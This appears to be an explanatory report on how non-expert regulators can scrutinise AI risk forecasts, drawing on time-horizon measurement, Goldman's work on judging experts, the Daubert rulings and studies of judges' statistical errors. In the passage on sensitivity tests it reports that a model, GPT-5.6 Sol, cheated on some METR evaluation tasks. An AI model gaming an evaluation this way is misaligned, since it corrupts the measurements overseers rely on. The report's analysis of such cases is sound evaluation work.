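# How non-expert regulators can scrutinize the methodology behind AI risk forecasts

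## AI risk forecasts and the officials who must judge them

An AI risk forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some date, or about how likely it is to cause some harm. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes produce these forecasts. Legislators, ministers and regulators have to act on them, and most have no training in machine learning or statistics.

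In September 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had to decide whether to sign Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The bill determined which models it covered by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them, so it rested on an implicit forecast that danger grows with size. Newsom vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

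Newsom did not define a trajectory analysis, and he put no probability on his own worry about small models. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he enlisted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to work on such an analysis. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted the bill, and he rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. Wiener was relying on who the advisers were, though Newsom had asked what the evidence was.

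Officials can also accept a forecast too easily. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected it in 2026. She was using the forecast to argue that a budget with 90% of its money allocated in advance was too rigid, according to the text of the speech reposted by the transatlantic business group EACCNY. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, then used a freedom of information request to get the Commission's sources. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that these were statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence, according to RTÉ.

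It is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong, because von der Leyen did not say what "approaching" human reasoning would look like. People who sell AI may well be right about it. But nobody outside the Commission could assess the forecast until a campaign group got the Commission to disclose its basis.

### Three kinds of forecast

To extrapolate a trend, forecasters fit a curve to past measurements and extend it into the future. Much of this work uses an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes how it measures time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on over a hundred software tasks and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the AI's chance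 of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fits trends to measurements of this sort. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the earlier rate and about 34-fold at the newer one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, but an official who sees a rising line on a chart will probably read it as one.

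A more ambitious method is to build a simulation model. The modeller chooses the quantities that seem to matter, such as the supply of computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research, sets rules for how each affects the others, and runs the model until some event occurs. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the modeller usually draws them from ranges and repeats the run many times, which produces a spread of dates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's model of the time until AI research and development is almost fully automated. That model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A simulation's output depends on its rules as well as its data, and the rules are mostly the modeller's judgement.

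Expert elicitation collects probability judgements from specialists by a set procedure, without an explicit model. In an exercise the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. Extinction probabilities have since come up in an American court, in the 2026 case of *Musk v. Altman*. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which reports the 2022 medians, argues that such figures are guesses because a forecaster needs past cases or a trusted theory to justify a probability, and extinction by AI has neither.

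That argument applies much less to a time-horizon trend, which is at least based on measurements. An official who hears "experts forecast" should therefore first find out which kind of forecast it is.

### The basic terms

Suppose a regulator must find the dangerous models among 1,000, of which 10 are dangerous. The base rate, meaning how common something is in the relevant group before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case, is 1%. Suppose also that the regulator's test has an error rate of 10%, meaning that it gives the wrong answer for one in ten models whose status the testers already know. The test will catch 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one in twelve of the 108 flagged models is dangerous. Someone who hears "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged model is 90% likely to be dangerous has overestimated the probability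 more than tenfold, and a regulator can see why without knowing any machine learning.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen; if only 40 do, the forecaster is overconfident. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median guess of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see four in ten outcomes fall outside the 20th-to-80th percentile range, so a clear miss here would be only weak evidence of poor calibration. Checking dozens of such ranges against outcomes would give much stronger evidence.

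A backtest provides more evidence by testing a model against past data. For example, a modeller might fit a trend model only to data up to 2023, then use it to predict the 2025 figure. If the prediction is 2 hours and the measured value was 4, the model was off by a factor of two. But the modeller already knows the 2025 figure and may have adjusted the model, deliberately or not, until it fitted.

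A sensitivity test changes one input and records how far the output moves. The change is sometimes modest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other results depend heavily on the input. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, about 71 if they were excluded, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and since May 2026 METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

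The GPT-5.6 Sol case should encourage lay readers. Fitting the curve takes training, but anyone can form a view on whether to count cheating as a pass, and that choice changed the result more than twentyfold.

The last two terms, admissibility and weight, come from the law. Admissibility is whether a court may hear a piece of evidence, and weight is how much the evidence counts once heard. For example, an official might think some harm is 10% likely and then receive a forecast of 50%. The official's estimate stays at 10% if they exclude the forecast, but rises to 20% if they admit it and give it a quarter of the weight. Gatekeeping is deciding whether expert evidence is reliable enough to consider at all.

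### Judging experts without being one

People have long asked how someone who cannot do expert work can judge those who can. Plato had Socrates wonder whether a layman could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Susan Haack, in *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush*, recalls the legal version, which the American jurist Learned Hand described in 1901. When each side brings its own expert, the jury must choose between them, even though the court called experts only because the jury was not competent in the subject.

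In *Experts* (2001), the standard modern treatment of the problem, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what evidence a novice could have for trusting one expert over a rival, and finds five possible sources.

A novice can first examine the experts' own arguments. Anyone can assess what Goldman calls exoteric statements, but much of an expert's case consists of esoteric ones, whose truth a novice cannot check. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression.

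Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, as Goldman shows with probabilities. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The endorsement should multiply a novice's odds on the claim by 80/20, or 4. A second expert with the same reliability, who reached the view independently, multiplies them by 4 again. Starting from even odds, the novice goes to 80% after one expert and about 94% after two. The second factor is the chance that the second expert agrees with the first when the claim is true, divided by the chance of agreeing when it is false. If the second expert merely follows the first, those two chances are equal, the factor is 1, and the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers there are. Evans, criticising a proposal that jurors simply follow expert consensus, adds that outsiders often cannot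 tell whether a consensus exists, or who belongs to the community that would hold it.

Credentials are the third source, and Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since a degree shows that established experts approved of its holder. The fourth is the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Von der Leyen's forecast does badly on these tests, because three chief executives in one industry are hardly independent witnesses and all three gain if governments believe them.

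Goldman thinks the fifth source, track record, may be the best, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. Ordinary people cannot work out the date of a distant eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the predicted day. An astronomer who keeps being right has shown expertise to people who still cannot do the astronomy. Officials can check short-range AI forecasts the same way, by waiting a year and comparing them with what happened. The method breaks down for catastrophes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same except for never going below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure which is better, even though the second forecaster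 might be overstating a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over.

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer is more doubtful than Goldman that lay people can judge between experts. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) sets out his argument, which considers four things a lay judge might do: second-guess the science directly, look for general failures of reasoning such as self-contradiction, go by the expert's demeanour, or go by credentials. The first requires expertise the judge is assumed to lack. Lay people will notice only a small share of reasoning failures, and demeanour has no particular connection to truth. Somebody has to vouch for whoever issued the credentials, and opposing experts often have equally good ones. Brewer concludes that when the rivals are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a lay judge will on average do no better than a coin toss. A verdict reached that way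 would be illegitimate even if correct, because the judge had no grounds for it. Brewer's remedy is a decision-maker with both legal authority and scientific training.

This objection is serious but narrower than it first appears. It assumes that the rival experts are equally sincere and have equal standing, and the four methods leave out track record, which Goldman considers the best source of evidence. Brewer also did not show how small a share of reasoning failures non-experts can see, which is an empirical question. Lay scrutiny could catch many bad forecasts if they often fail at points like the scoring of cheats, but it is close to useless if most fail for reasons only experts can detect.

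### Why courts are useful, and where regulators differ

Courts have left the best record of lay people judging expert methods. A judge cannot put off a case until the science matures. Judges commonly explain their rulings on experts in writing, and a higher court can review them, although Dillon notes that US appeal courts overturn decisions on admissibility only for an abuse of discretion. Under Rule 702, federal judges consider whether the expert's knowledge will help, whether the testimony is based on sufficient facts, and whether the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Since 1993 they have interpreted that rule using the Daubert test, which covers whether the expert's method is reliable. Many scholars think judges do this poorly and fall back on stereotypes and rules of thumb. Even if those scholars are right, the record is useful because later readers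 can see in a written ruling where the reasoning went wrong.

Courts keep out doubtful science partly because, as Goldman observes, they assume that jurors are likely to be influenced by whatever expert testimony they hear. A regulator has no jury to protect and can read a weak forecast and give it little weight, so for regulators, how much weight a forecast deserves matters more than whether to admit it. Regulators still need to be careful, since a confidently stated number can sway a commissioner as easily as a juror.

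A regulator can also investigate. An agency can ask for forecasters' track records and hire people to rerun the model, whereas a juror, as Goldman points out, cannot go out and collect the witnesses' track records. Dillon wants courts to employ staff scientists for a similar reason, so that the institution has the expertise even when the judge lacks it. AISI already gives the British government something similar by running its own measurements.

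The hardest difference between a regulator and a judge is that a regulator who does nothing has still made a decision. When a judge excludes an expert, the law supplies a default, and the side with the burden of proof may lose. A regulator who rejects a forecast of harm leaves the technology on its present course. That is sensible only if the harm is unlikely or small, and this judgment is itself a forecast. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 among its examples of calls for more evidence, and argues that too high a bar can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. Newsom did not treat the veto as the end of the matter. He still had to decide what California should do about large models in the meantime, and he had no better forecast than the one implicit in the bill he had rejected.

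## The Bendectin cases and the Daubert test for expert evidence

The Daubert test takes its name from a lawsuit over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that doctors in the United States prescribed to about 17.5 million pregnant women between 1957 and 1982. Jason Daubert and another child, both with incompletely developed limbs, sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, arguing that the Bendectin their mothers had taken caused the defects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the evidence in its final opinion on the case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), published in the Environmental Law Reporter.

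Nobody knew how a drug might stunt a limb in the womb, so the children could not trace a biological path from Bendectin to their limb defects. Fewer than one baby in 1,000 has a limb defect, and most birth defects have no known cause. The children therefore had to rely on statistics. The Ninth Circuit accepted that statistics can show causation in principle. For example, if 50 strangers fall ill after eating at the same restaurant, it is reasonable to blame the food even if none is left to test.

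Many published studies had examined women who took Bendectin, and every one concluded that the drug did not cause birth defects. The Food and Drug Administration agreed. The children's experts offered three kinds of evidence that it did. Some reanalysed data from the published studies and reported a link that the original researchers had not found. Others cited birth defects in laboratory animals, and a third group cited Bendectin's chemical resemblance to drugs already suspected of causing birth defects. The experts were qualified, and one had written 125 papers. But the result of a reanalysis depends heavily on which data the analyst keeps, and the epidemiologists who did the reanalyses had not explained why they used only some of the available data.

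### From general acceptance to reliability

The children first lost under a rule from 1923. In *Frye v. United States*, a criminal defendant wanted to call the scientist who had given him an early lie detector test based on changes in blood pressure. The court refused because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under *Frye*, an expert had to show that colleagues accepted the method, and the judge did not have to ask whether they were right. *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) records the usual complaints: a new method may be sound before anyone has had time to accept it, and counting how many experts accept a method is difficult and may settle little.

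In 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 702, which does not mention general acceptance, had displaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Seven of the justices also set out a new test, under which the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable and whether it bears on the dispute. To judge reliability, the judge may consider whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what the technique's error rate is, whether there are standards for applying it, and whether the field accepts it. None of these factors is required.

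An expert now had to give the judge some reason to think the method worked, even if the whole profession used it. The change also helped some experts, because judges could now admit a method that only a minority accepted. *The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) points out that the justices thought they were loosening the rules overall. The Bendectin plaintiffs had won, and their case went back to the Ninth Circuit.

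### Why the plaintiffs lost again

Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the 1995 opinion, described the judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". They still had to decide whether the witnesses were doing good science, and an expert's own assurance was not enough.

Kozinski first asked whether the experts had done their research for the lawsuit, a question that was not on the Supreme Court's list. He reasoned that scientists who reached a finding before any lawyer contacted them had no fee to gain from it, and that the earlier record makes the finding harder to adjust later. He added that independent research usually has to satisfy a funder, and that few scientists will already be studying the exact question in a case, which limits a lawyer's ability to shop for a favorable expert. None of the children's experts claimed to have studied Bendectin's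 effect on limbs before joining this litigation or a related case.

Kozinski then noted that none of these experts had published their Bendectin work in a scientific journal, although Bendectin cases had been running for more than a decade. Research can go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as being too recent, but a finding that a drug taken by millions of women harmed their babies would have interested any medical journal, and the experts had published plenty on other subjects. He also noted that peer reviewers might have caught the arithmetical errors in expert testimony in other Bendectin cases.

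Testing and error rate were much less useful factors, and hardly applied in the case that produced them. Most of the experts had drawn different conclusions from other people's studies, and it makes little sense to ask for the error rate of a reinterpretation. Kozinski added that even where an error rate exists, somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable, and the Supreme Court had not said how.

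Officials could adapt the question about the lawsuit and ask an AI forecaster whether the method existed before the policy dispute or was built to win it. The answer can make officials more or less suspicious, but it can't show whether the method is sound. Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, whose practitioners work mainly for the courts. Much AI forecasting is likewise written to inform policy, so officials who rejected every forecast written for that purpose would have few left to use.

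The court excluded most of the experts' testimony on a ground separate from these two questions. The Supreme Court called it "fit", meaning that testimony must help to answer the question the court has to decide. These experts had written their statements while *Frye* was still the law, and Kozinski would have been inclined to let them go back and defend their methods if their evidence had not also failed on fit. The exception was Dr. Palmer, who was willing to testify that Bendectin had caused these children's defects. He had examined their medical records but could not explain how he had ruled out other causes, and the court excluded his testimony for lack of any stated method.

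Under California law, the plaintiffs had to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused these children's defects. Suppose that limb defects normally occur in 1 of every 1,000 births, but in 1.5 of every 1,000 among women who took the drug. Then 2 of every 3 affected children in the exposed group would have had the defect anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any one child's defect is a third. In general, if the drug multiplies the risk by R and there is no other evidence about the particular child, the chance is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds 50% only when R is greater than 2. None of the experts claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. They would say only that it was "capable of causing" such defects, and the court held that this could not help a jury decide whether it had caused these.

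Kozinski conceded in a footnote that this standard will sometimes be unjust, and it would be the wrong standard for a regulator. Suppose, contrary to the published studies, that Bendectin had raised the rate from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000. Over 17.5 million pregnancies, that is about 8,750 additional children with limb defects. None of them could have won in court on those statistics alone, but a drug agency that ignored the same figures would have made a serious mistake. An agency's decision threshold is the probability of harm above which the harm that acting would be likely to prevent outweighs the downsides of acting, and it can be far below 50%. Officials can borrow the idea of fit from the courts and should ask whether a forecast bears on the decision at hand, but that decision has to determine how high a probability is enough.

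### What experts have had to show since

The Supreme Court considered how experts get from evidence to a conclusion in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner was an electrician who worked on a city's transformers. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court in his case, the city found in 1983 that the coolant in some of them contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Joiner later developed lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult whose exposure had been far smaller, and the mice had a different kind of cancer.

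In *Joiner*, the trial judge excluded the experts and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" and need not accept an expert's word that the gap is small. After *Joiner*, an expert with good data and a respectable method also had to justify the inference from the data to the conclusion. In *Daubert*, the justices had told judges to evaluate experts' methods and not their conclusions, and *Joiner* made the two much harder to separate.

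This may be the most useful of the rulings for someone reading an AI forecast. A researcher can carefully measure time horizons on software tasks and then predict when AI will run a laboratory. An official does not have to check the time-horizon curve to ask why success on those tasks should carry over to the laboratory.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must screen all expert testimony, including testimony based on skill or experience rather than scientific knowledge. The case followed a fatal accident, after which a tyre specialist proposed to testify that the burst tyre had a manufacturing defect, based on looking at it and feeling it. Under the ruling, such experts must show that they worked as rigorously as they would outside court, and the judge may apply whichever *Daubert* factors suit the field. A forecaster who relies on judgement built from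 experience is in much the same position as the tyre specialist.

An amendment in 2000 wrote these rulings into Rule 702 as its conditions on facts, method and application. Many judges still treated thin data or careless application as a question of how much weight the jury should give the testimony. *Rule 702 A Circuit by Circuit Guide* (2024) reports that the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules concluded that courts had been "far more lenient" than any reasonable reading of the rule allowed.

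The committee responded with the amendment of December 2023. The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every condition in the rule. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method, so an expert cannot use a sound method and then claim more than it supports. Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changed. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony Under Federal Rule of Evidence*, a guide from a network of law firms, describes a higher bar. The committee's notes call the change a clarification, though JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard* suggests that it may have altered what judges do in practice. This version of the rule was in force when a federal judge ruled on AI risk testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026.

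"More likely than not" applies to whether the testimony is reliable, not to whether the predicted event will happen. An expert who puts the chance of some disaster at 5% could meet that standard if there are good grounds for the 5%.

The committee has also been working on machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold such evidence to the standards of Rule 702, according to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). Otherwise a party could avoid scrutiny by submitting a program's analysis instead of calling a witness. The draft drew more than 70 written comments, and critics including the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called it too broad. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to recommend action for the time being, and in June its parent committee sent the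 draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled a small conference with technical experts for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

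### Whether the rules changed outcomes

RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001) is the best-known study of *Daubert*'s effect on federal civil cases. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill read 399 opinions that federal trial judges issued between 1980 and mid-1999. According to a summary by the law professor Jurs (2015) in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, the chance that reliability came up as an issue rose from 68–71% in the four years before *Daubert* to 76–89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find an expert unreliable. Exclusions later fell back, and Dixon and Gill took this to mean that parties had started to bring better evidence, as UPI (2002) reported. That is plausible, but exclusions could also have fallen because lawyers stopped bringing the weakest cases.

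Written opinions are an unrepresentative sample, because judges tend to write them when an issue is disputed. Jurs surveyed state trial judges and got a very different impression of ordinary practice. Two-thirds said that a challenge to an expert's reliability came up in no more than 5% of cases with experts. Among those who had ruled on such a challenge, 43% had never limited an expert's testimony. Only 158 of the 996 judges he approached gave complete answers, and they sat in state rather than federal courts, so his figures are not strictly comparable with those from written opinions. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most experts testify without anyone testing their methods.

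Cheng and Yoon looked at what defendants did instead of relying on opinions or surveys. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* is stricter than *Frye*, defendants in *Frye* states have a reason to move their cases, and the share they move should fall once their state adopts *Daubert* too.

Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in 1997, while neighbouring New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut with five New York counties and found that the switch had no statistically significant effect on the share of cases moved to federal court. They then compared 16 states from 1994 to 2000, controlling for differences between states and between years, and found that adopting *Daubert* changed that share by only about 0.005 percentage points. They took the results as strong support for the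 view that the choice of test makes no practical difference.

Cheng and Yoon found no effect from adopting *Daubert*, but their figures do not rule one out. Defendants moved an average of 0.31% of Connecticut's injury cases to federal court in the three years before the switch, and 0.30% in the three years after it. In the New York counties, the average rose from 0.57% to 0.70%. Connecticut's rate therefore fell by about 0.15 percentage points relative to New York's, which is about half of Connecticut's whole rate. A fall is what one would expect if *Daubert* were stricter, though with only one figure a year for each place, it could easily be chance. The 16-state estimate could not rule out an effect of 0.15 points either, because its margin of error was about 0.17 points either way.

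Jurs and DeVito repeated the analysis with about 4 million cases and got the opposite result. After the federal courts adopted *Daubert*, defendants in *Frye* states moved a larger share of cases to federal court, and that share fell when a state later adopted *Daubert* itself. They argue that Cheng and Yoon miscounted the cases, and that the fall in Connecticut is statistically significant when the right cases are counted. Both teams measured what defence lawyers expected to gain, and neither counted how many experts were excluded.

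*Daubert* probably did make federal courts stricter. Cheng and Yoon accept that it led federal judges to scrutinise science more closely, but they doubted whether a state's formal choice of test adds anything. The size of the effect is much less certain. It is also too early to say much about the 2023 amendment. There are counts of excluded experts on patent damages, but they come from a consultancy and cover one field, and we could infer little about toxicology or AI from a trend in royalty disputes.

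### Who decides the science, and who pays

The most common criticism of *Daubert* is that it has judges substitute their own view of the science for the scientists'. Kozinski more or less admitted this when he described the job as settling disputes among "respected, well-credentialed scientists" in areas with no consensus. His defence was that a judge examines the basis for an expert's opinion and leaves others to decide whether the opinion is true. That fairly describes his treatment of Dr. Palmer, who had offered no basis, but it is less convincing for *Joiner*. Deciding how much a tumour in a mouse reveals about an electrician's cancer is a question of toxicology. Many judges have a poor grasp even of the *Daubert* factors. O'Donohue and Gupta (2025), in *Admitting Science*, argue that both *Frye* and *Daubert* are of questionable validity as ways of distinguishing knowledge from other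 claims.

Critics also object that the burden of the Daubert test falls mostly on injured people. A plaintiff in a drug or chemical case usually needs an expert to prove causation, so excluding the expert often ends the case before a jury hears it. In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts and usually succeeded in defending their own, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's experts. The result of a reliability test should not depend so much on who brings the challenge, although these figures alone cannot show whether plaintiffs' experts were worse or judges were harder on them.

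Defenders of the test reply that plaintiffs have the burden of proof anyway, and that admitting bad science also harms people. Bendectin is their best example. Merrell Dow stopped making it in 1983 because of the lawsuits, and American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

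The reply is strong for Bendectin because many researchers had studied the drug and all had reached the same conclusion, but it is much weaker when nobody has done the studies. A family cannot pay for ten years of epidemiology, and if a court excludes the evidence they do have, the manufacturer benefits from the lack of research. Most forecasts of serious harm from AI resemble the case of an unstudied chemical more than that of Bendectin. An official who applied *Daubert* to them strictly would often exclude everything, and AI developers would benefit from the missing evidence even though they are best placed to provide it.

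## How well judges understand statistical evidence

The Daubert test works only if judges can tell a sound method from an unsound one. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 American state judges to find out whether they understood the criteria the Supreme Court had set out. The survey used a stratified random sample, with each group of judges represented in proportion to its numbers, and had a response rate of 71% for the telephone interview. Its results are therefore likely to be more representative than those of Jurs, whose response rate was much lower.

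The judges overwhelmingly supported gatekeeping, whichever test their own state used. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rate. Falsifiability is the idea that a scientific theory must make claims that evidence could prove wrong. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance, the old *Frye* criterion, than to the other criteria.

The 4 per cent figure, about 16 of the 400 judges, depends on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Explaining a concept to an interviewer is also harder than using it. A judge who cannot define an error rate may still think to ask a fingerprint examiner how often examiners make mistakes. So the survey is good evidence that judges lacked the vocabulary of the Daubert test, but weaker evidence that they ruled badly. Experiments come closer to testing how judges rule, because the judges see some evidence and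 have to make a decision.

### Experiments with flawed research

The psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked judges to consider expert testimony for a sexual harassment case. The expert, a social psychologist, had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of her study, and others read about one of three flawed versions. One had no control group to compare the men with. Another had a confound, meaning that the groups differed in something besides the material they saw. In the third, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results.

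In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera recalls that only 17% of the judges said they would admit the testimony. Their answers did not depend on the study's quality or on whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it.

Judges with scientific training did slightly better. They rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded one lower. They were no better at marking down the study with no control group, though that flaw is probably the easiest to explain. The judges had chosen for themselves whether to study science, so something other than the training may explain the difference.

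*Variations in reliability and validity* (Chorn and Kovera, 2019) reports a similar experiment with judges, lawyers and mock jurors. The expert was a psychologist who had tested a student's intelligence. The researchers varied the test's reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results, and its validity, which is whether it measures intelligence. Neither affected the participants' decisions. The judges were inclined to let the expert testify, whereas most judges in the harassment experiment would have kept the expert out. Judges in both experiments failed to distinguish good research from bad, so a high rate of exclusion does not show that judges are examining methods carefully.

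In a real case, the opposing lawyers have an incentive to point out flaws to the judge. That should make real rulings better than the experimental ones, if the lawyers notice the flaws. Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers the harassment materials, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. When planning their cross-examination, the lawyers rarely raised problems with the study's design, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

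### Base rates, anchors and hindsight

*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes several experiments in which judges had to reason about numbers. In one, magistrate judges read about a barrel that broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secure a barrel negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a safely secured one has a 1% chance. The judges had to say how likely it was that negligence caused the accident.

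Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 negligently, and 90 of those would break loose. They would secure the other 99,900 safely, and 999 of those would break loose. Negligence therefore accounts for 90 of 1,089 accidents, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%. About as many chose 76–100%, probably because they took the 90% figure to be the answer. The judges did fairly well compared with doctors, fewer than 20% of whom had solved a nearly identical medical problem. But the judges had only four ranges to choose from, so some must have guessed correctly. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), the same researchers' first report of the experiment, concluded that judges were somewhat less prone to this mistake than lay people.

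Irrelevant numbers also influence judges, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Guthrie and his colleagues asked judges to award damages to a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident. They told 37 judges that he wanted "a significant monetary payment", and another 38 that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks. The first group awarded an average of $808,000 and the second $2.21 million. A few very large awards account for much of that gap, but the median also rose, from $700,000 to $1 million.

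In another experiment, a low number reduced the amount judges awarded. Fifty judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss a similar case for being worth less than $75,000. Nearly all of them correctly rejected the motion and then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from 66 judges who had not seen the motion. Likewise, an official who hears a forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% may well raise their own estimate, even after deciding that the forecaster is not credible.

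Hindsight is a problem for anyone who checks a forecaster's track record. In one study, judges read about a prisoner's appeal against a court sanction, were told it had ended in one of three ways, and said which of the three had been the most likely beforehand. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the sanction, 81.5% said this had been the most likely outcome, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% in the two groups told of other outcomes.

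But the judges resisted hindsight bias when deciding whether a police officer had legal grounds to search a car. Among those who had to decide before the search, 23.9% thought there were grounds, compared with 27.7% of those who knew the officer had gone on to find ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. The difference was not statistically significant. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on searches made the judges work through its rules instead of relying on intuition. But the judges also had to make a ruling, whereas in the prisoner's case they only had to predict one, so we can't be sure the rules explain the result.

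People who give the intuitive but wrong answer to a problem often don't realise that it was difficult, so they are unlikely to ask for help with it. Researchers gave 252 Florida judges this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but 69% of the judges said 10. Those judges estimated, on average, that 91% of their colleagues would get it right, while the judges who had solved it estimated 65%.

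### Evidence that judges do better in practice

*The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Diamond, 2014) argues that earlier researchers had looked for the wrong thing, a numerical error rate. Judges seldom discuss one, but they often discuss whether a method is likely to give wrong answers, which is much the same question. Meixner and Diamond counted the words that judges spent on each consideration in 208 federal cases. Judges discussed error in this broader sense more often, and at greater length, than any other Daubert factor. What they wrote about it also predicted whether they admitted the evidence.

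This is reasonable evidence that judges try to assess methods directly and don't just defer to journals or professional consensus. But a judge can discuss a method at length and still misunderstand it. Schachtman Law's *Scientific illiteracy among the judiciary* (2012) quotes a 2011 opinion by the federal judge overseeing a large group of lawsuits over the diabetes drug Avandia. One trial had found a trend towards harm with a p-value of 0.08, and the judge wrongly took this to mean a 92% likelihood that the difference was not due to chance.

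A p-value of 0.08 means that if the drug made no difference, researchers would still see a gap at least that large 8% of the time. To work out the probability that the drug is harmful, one also needs to know how plausible the harm was before the trial, just as the judges in the barrel experiment needed to know how often workers are negligent.

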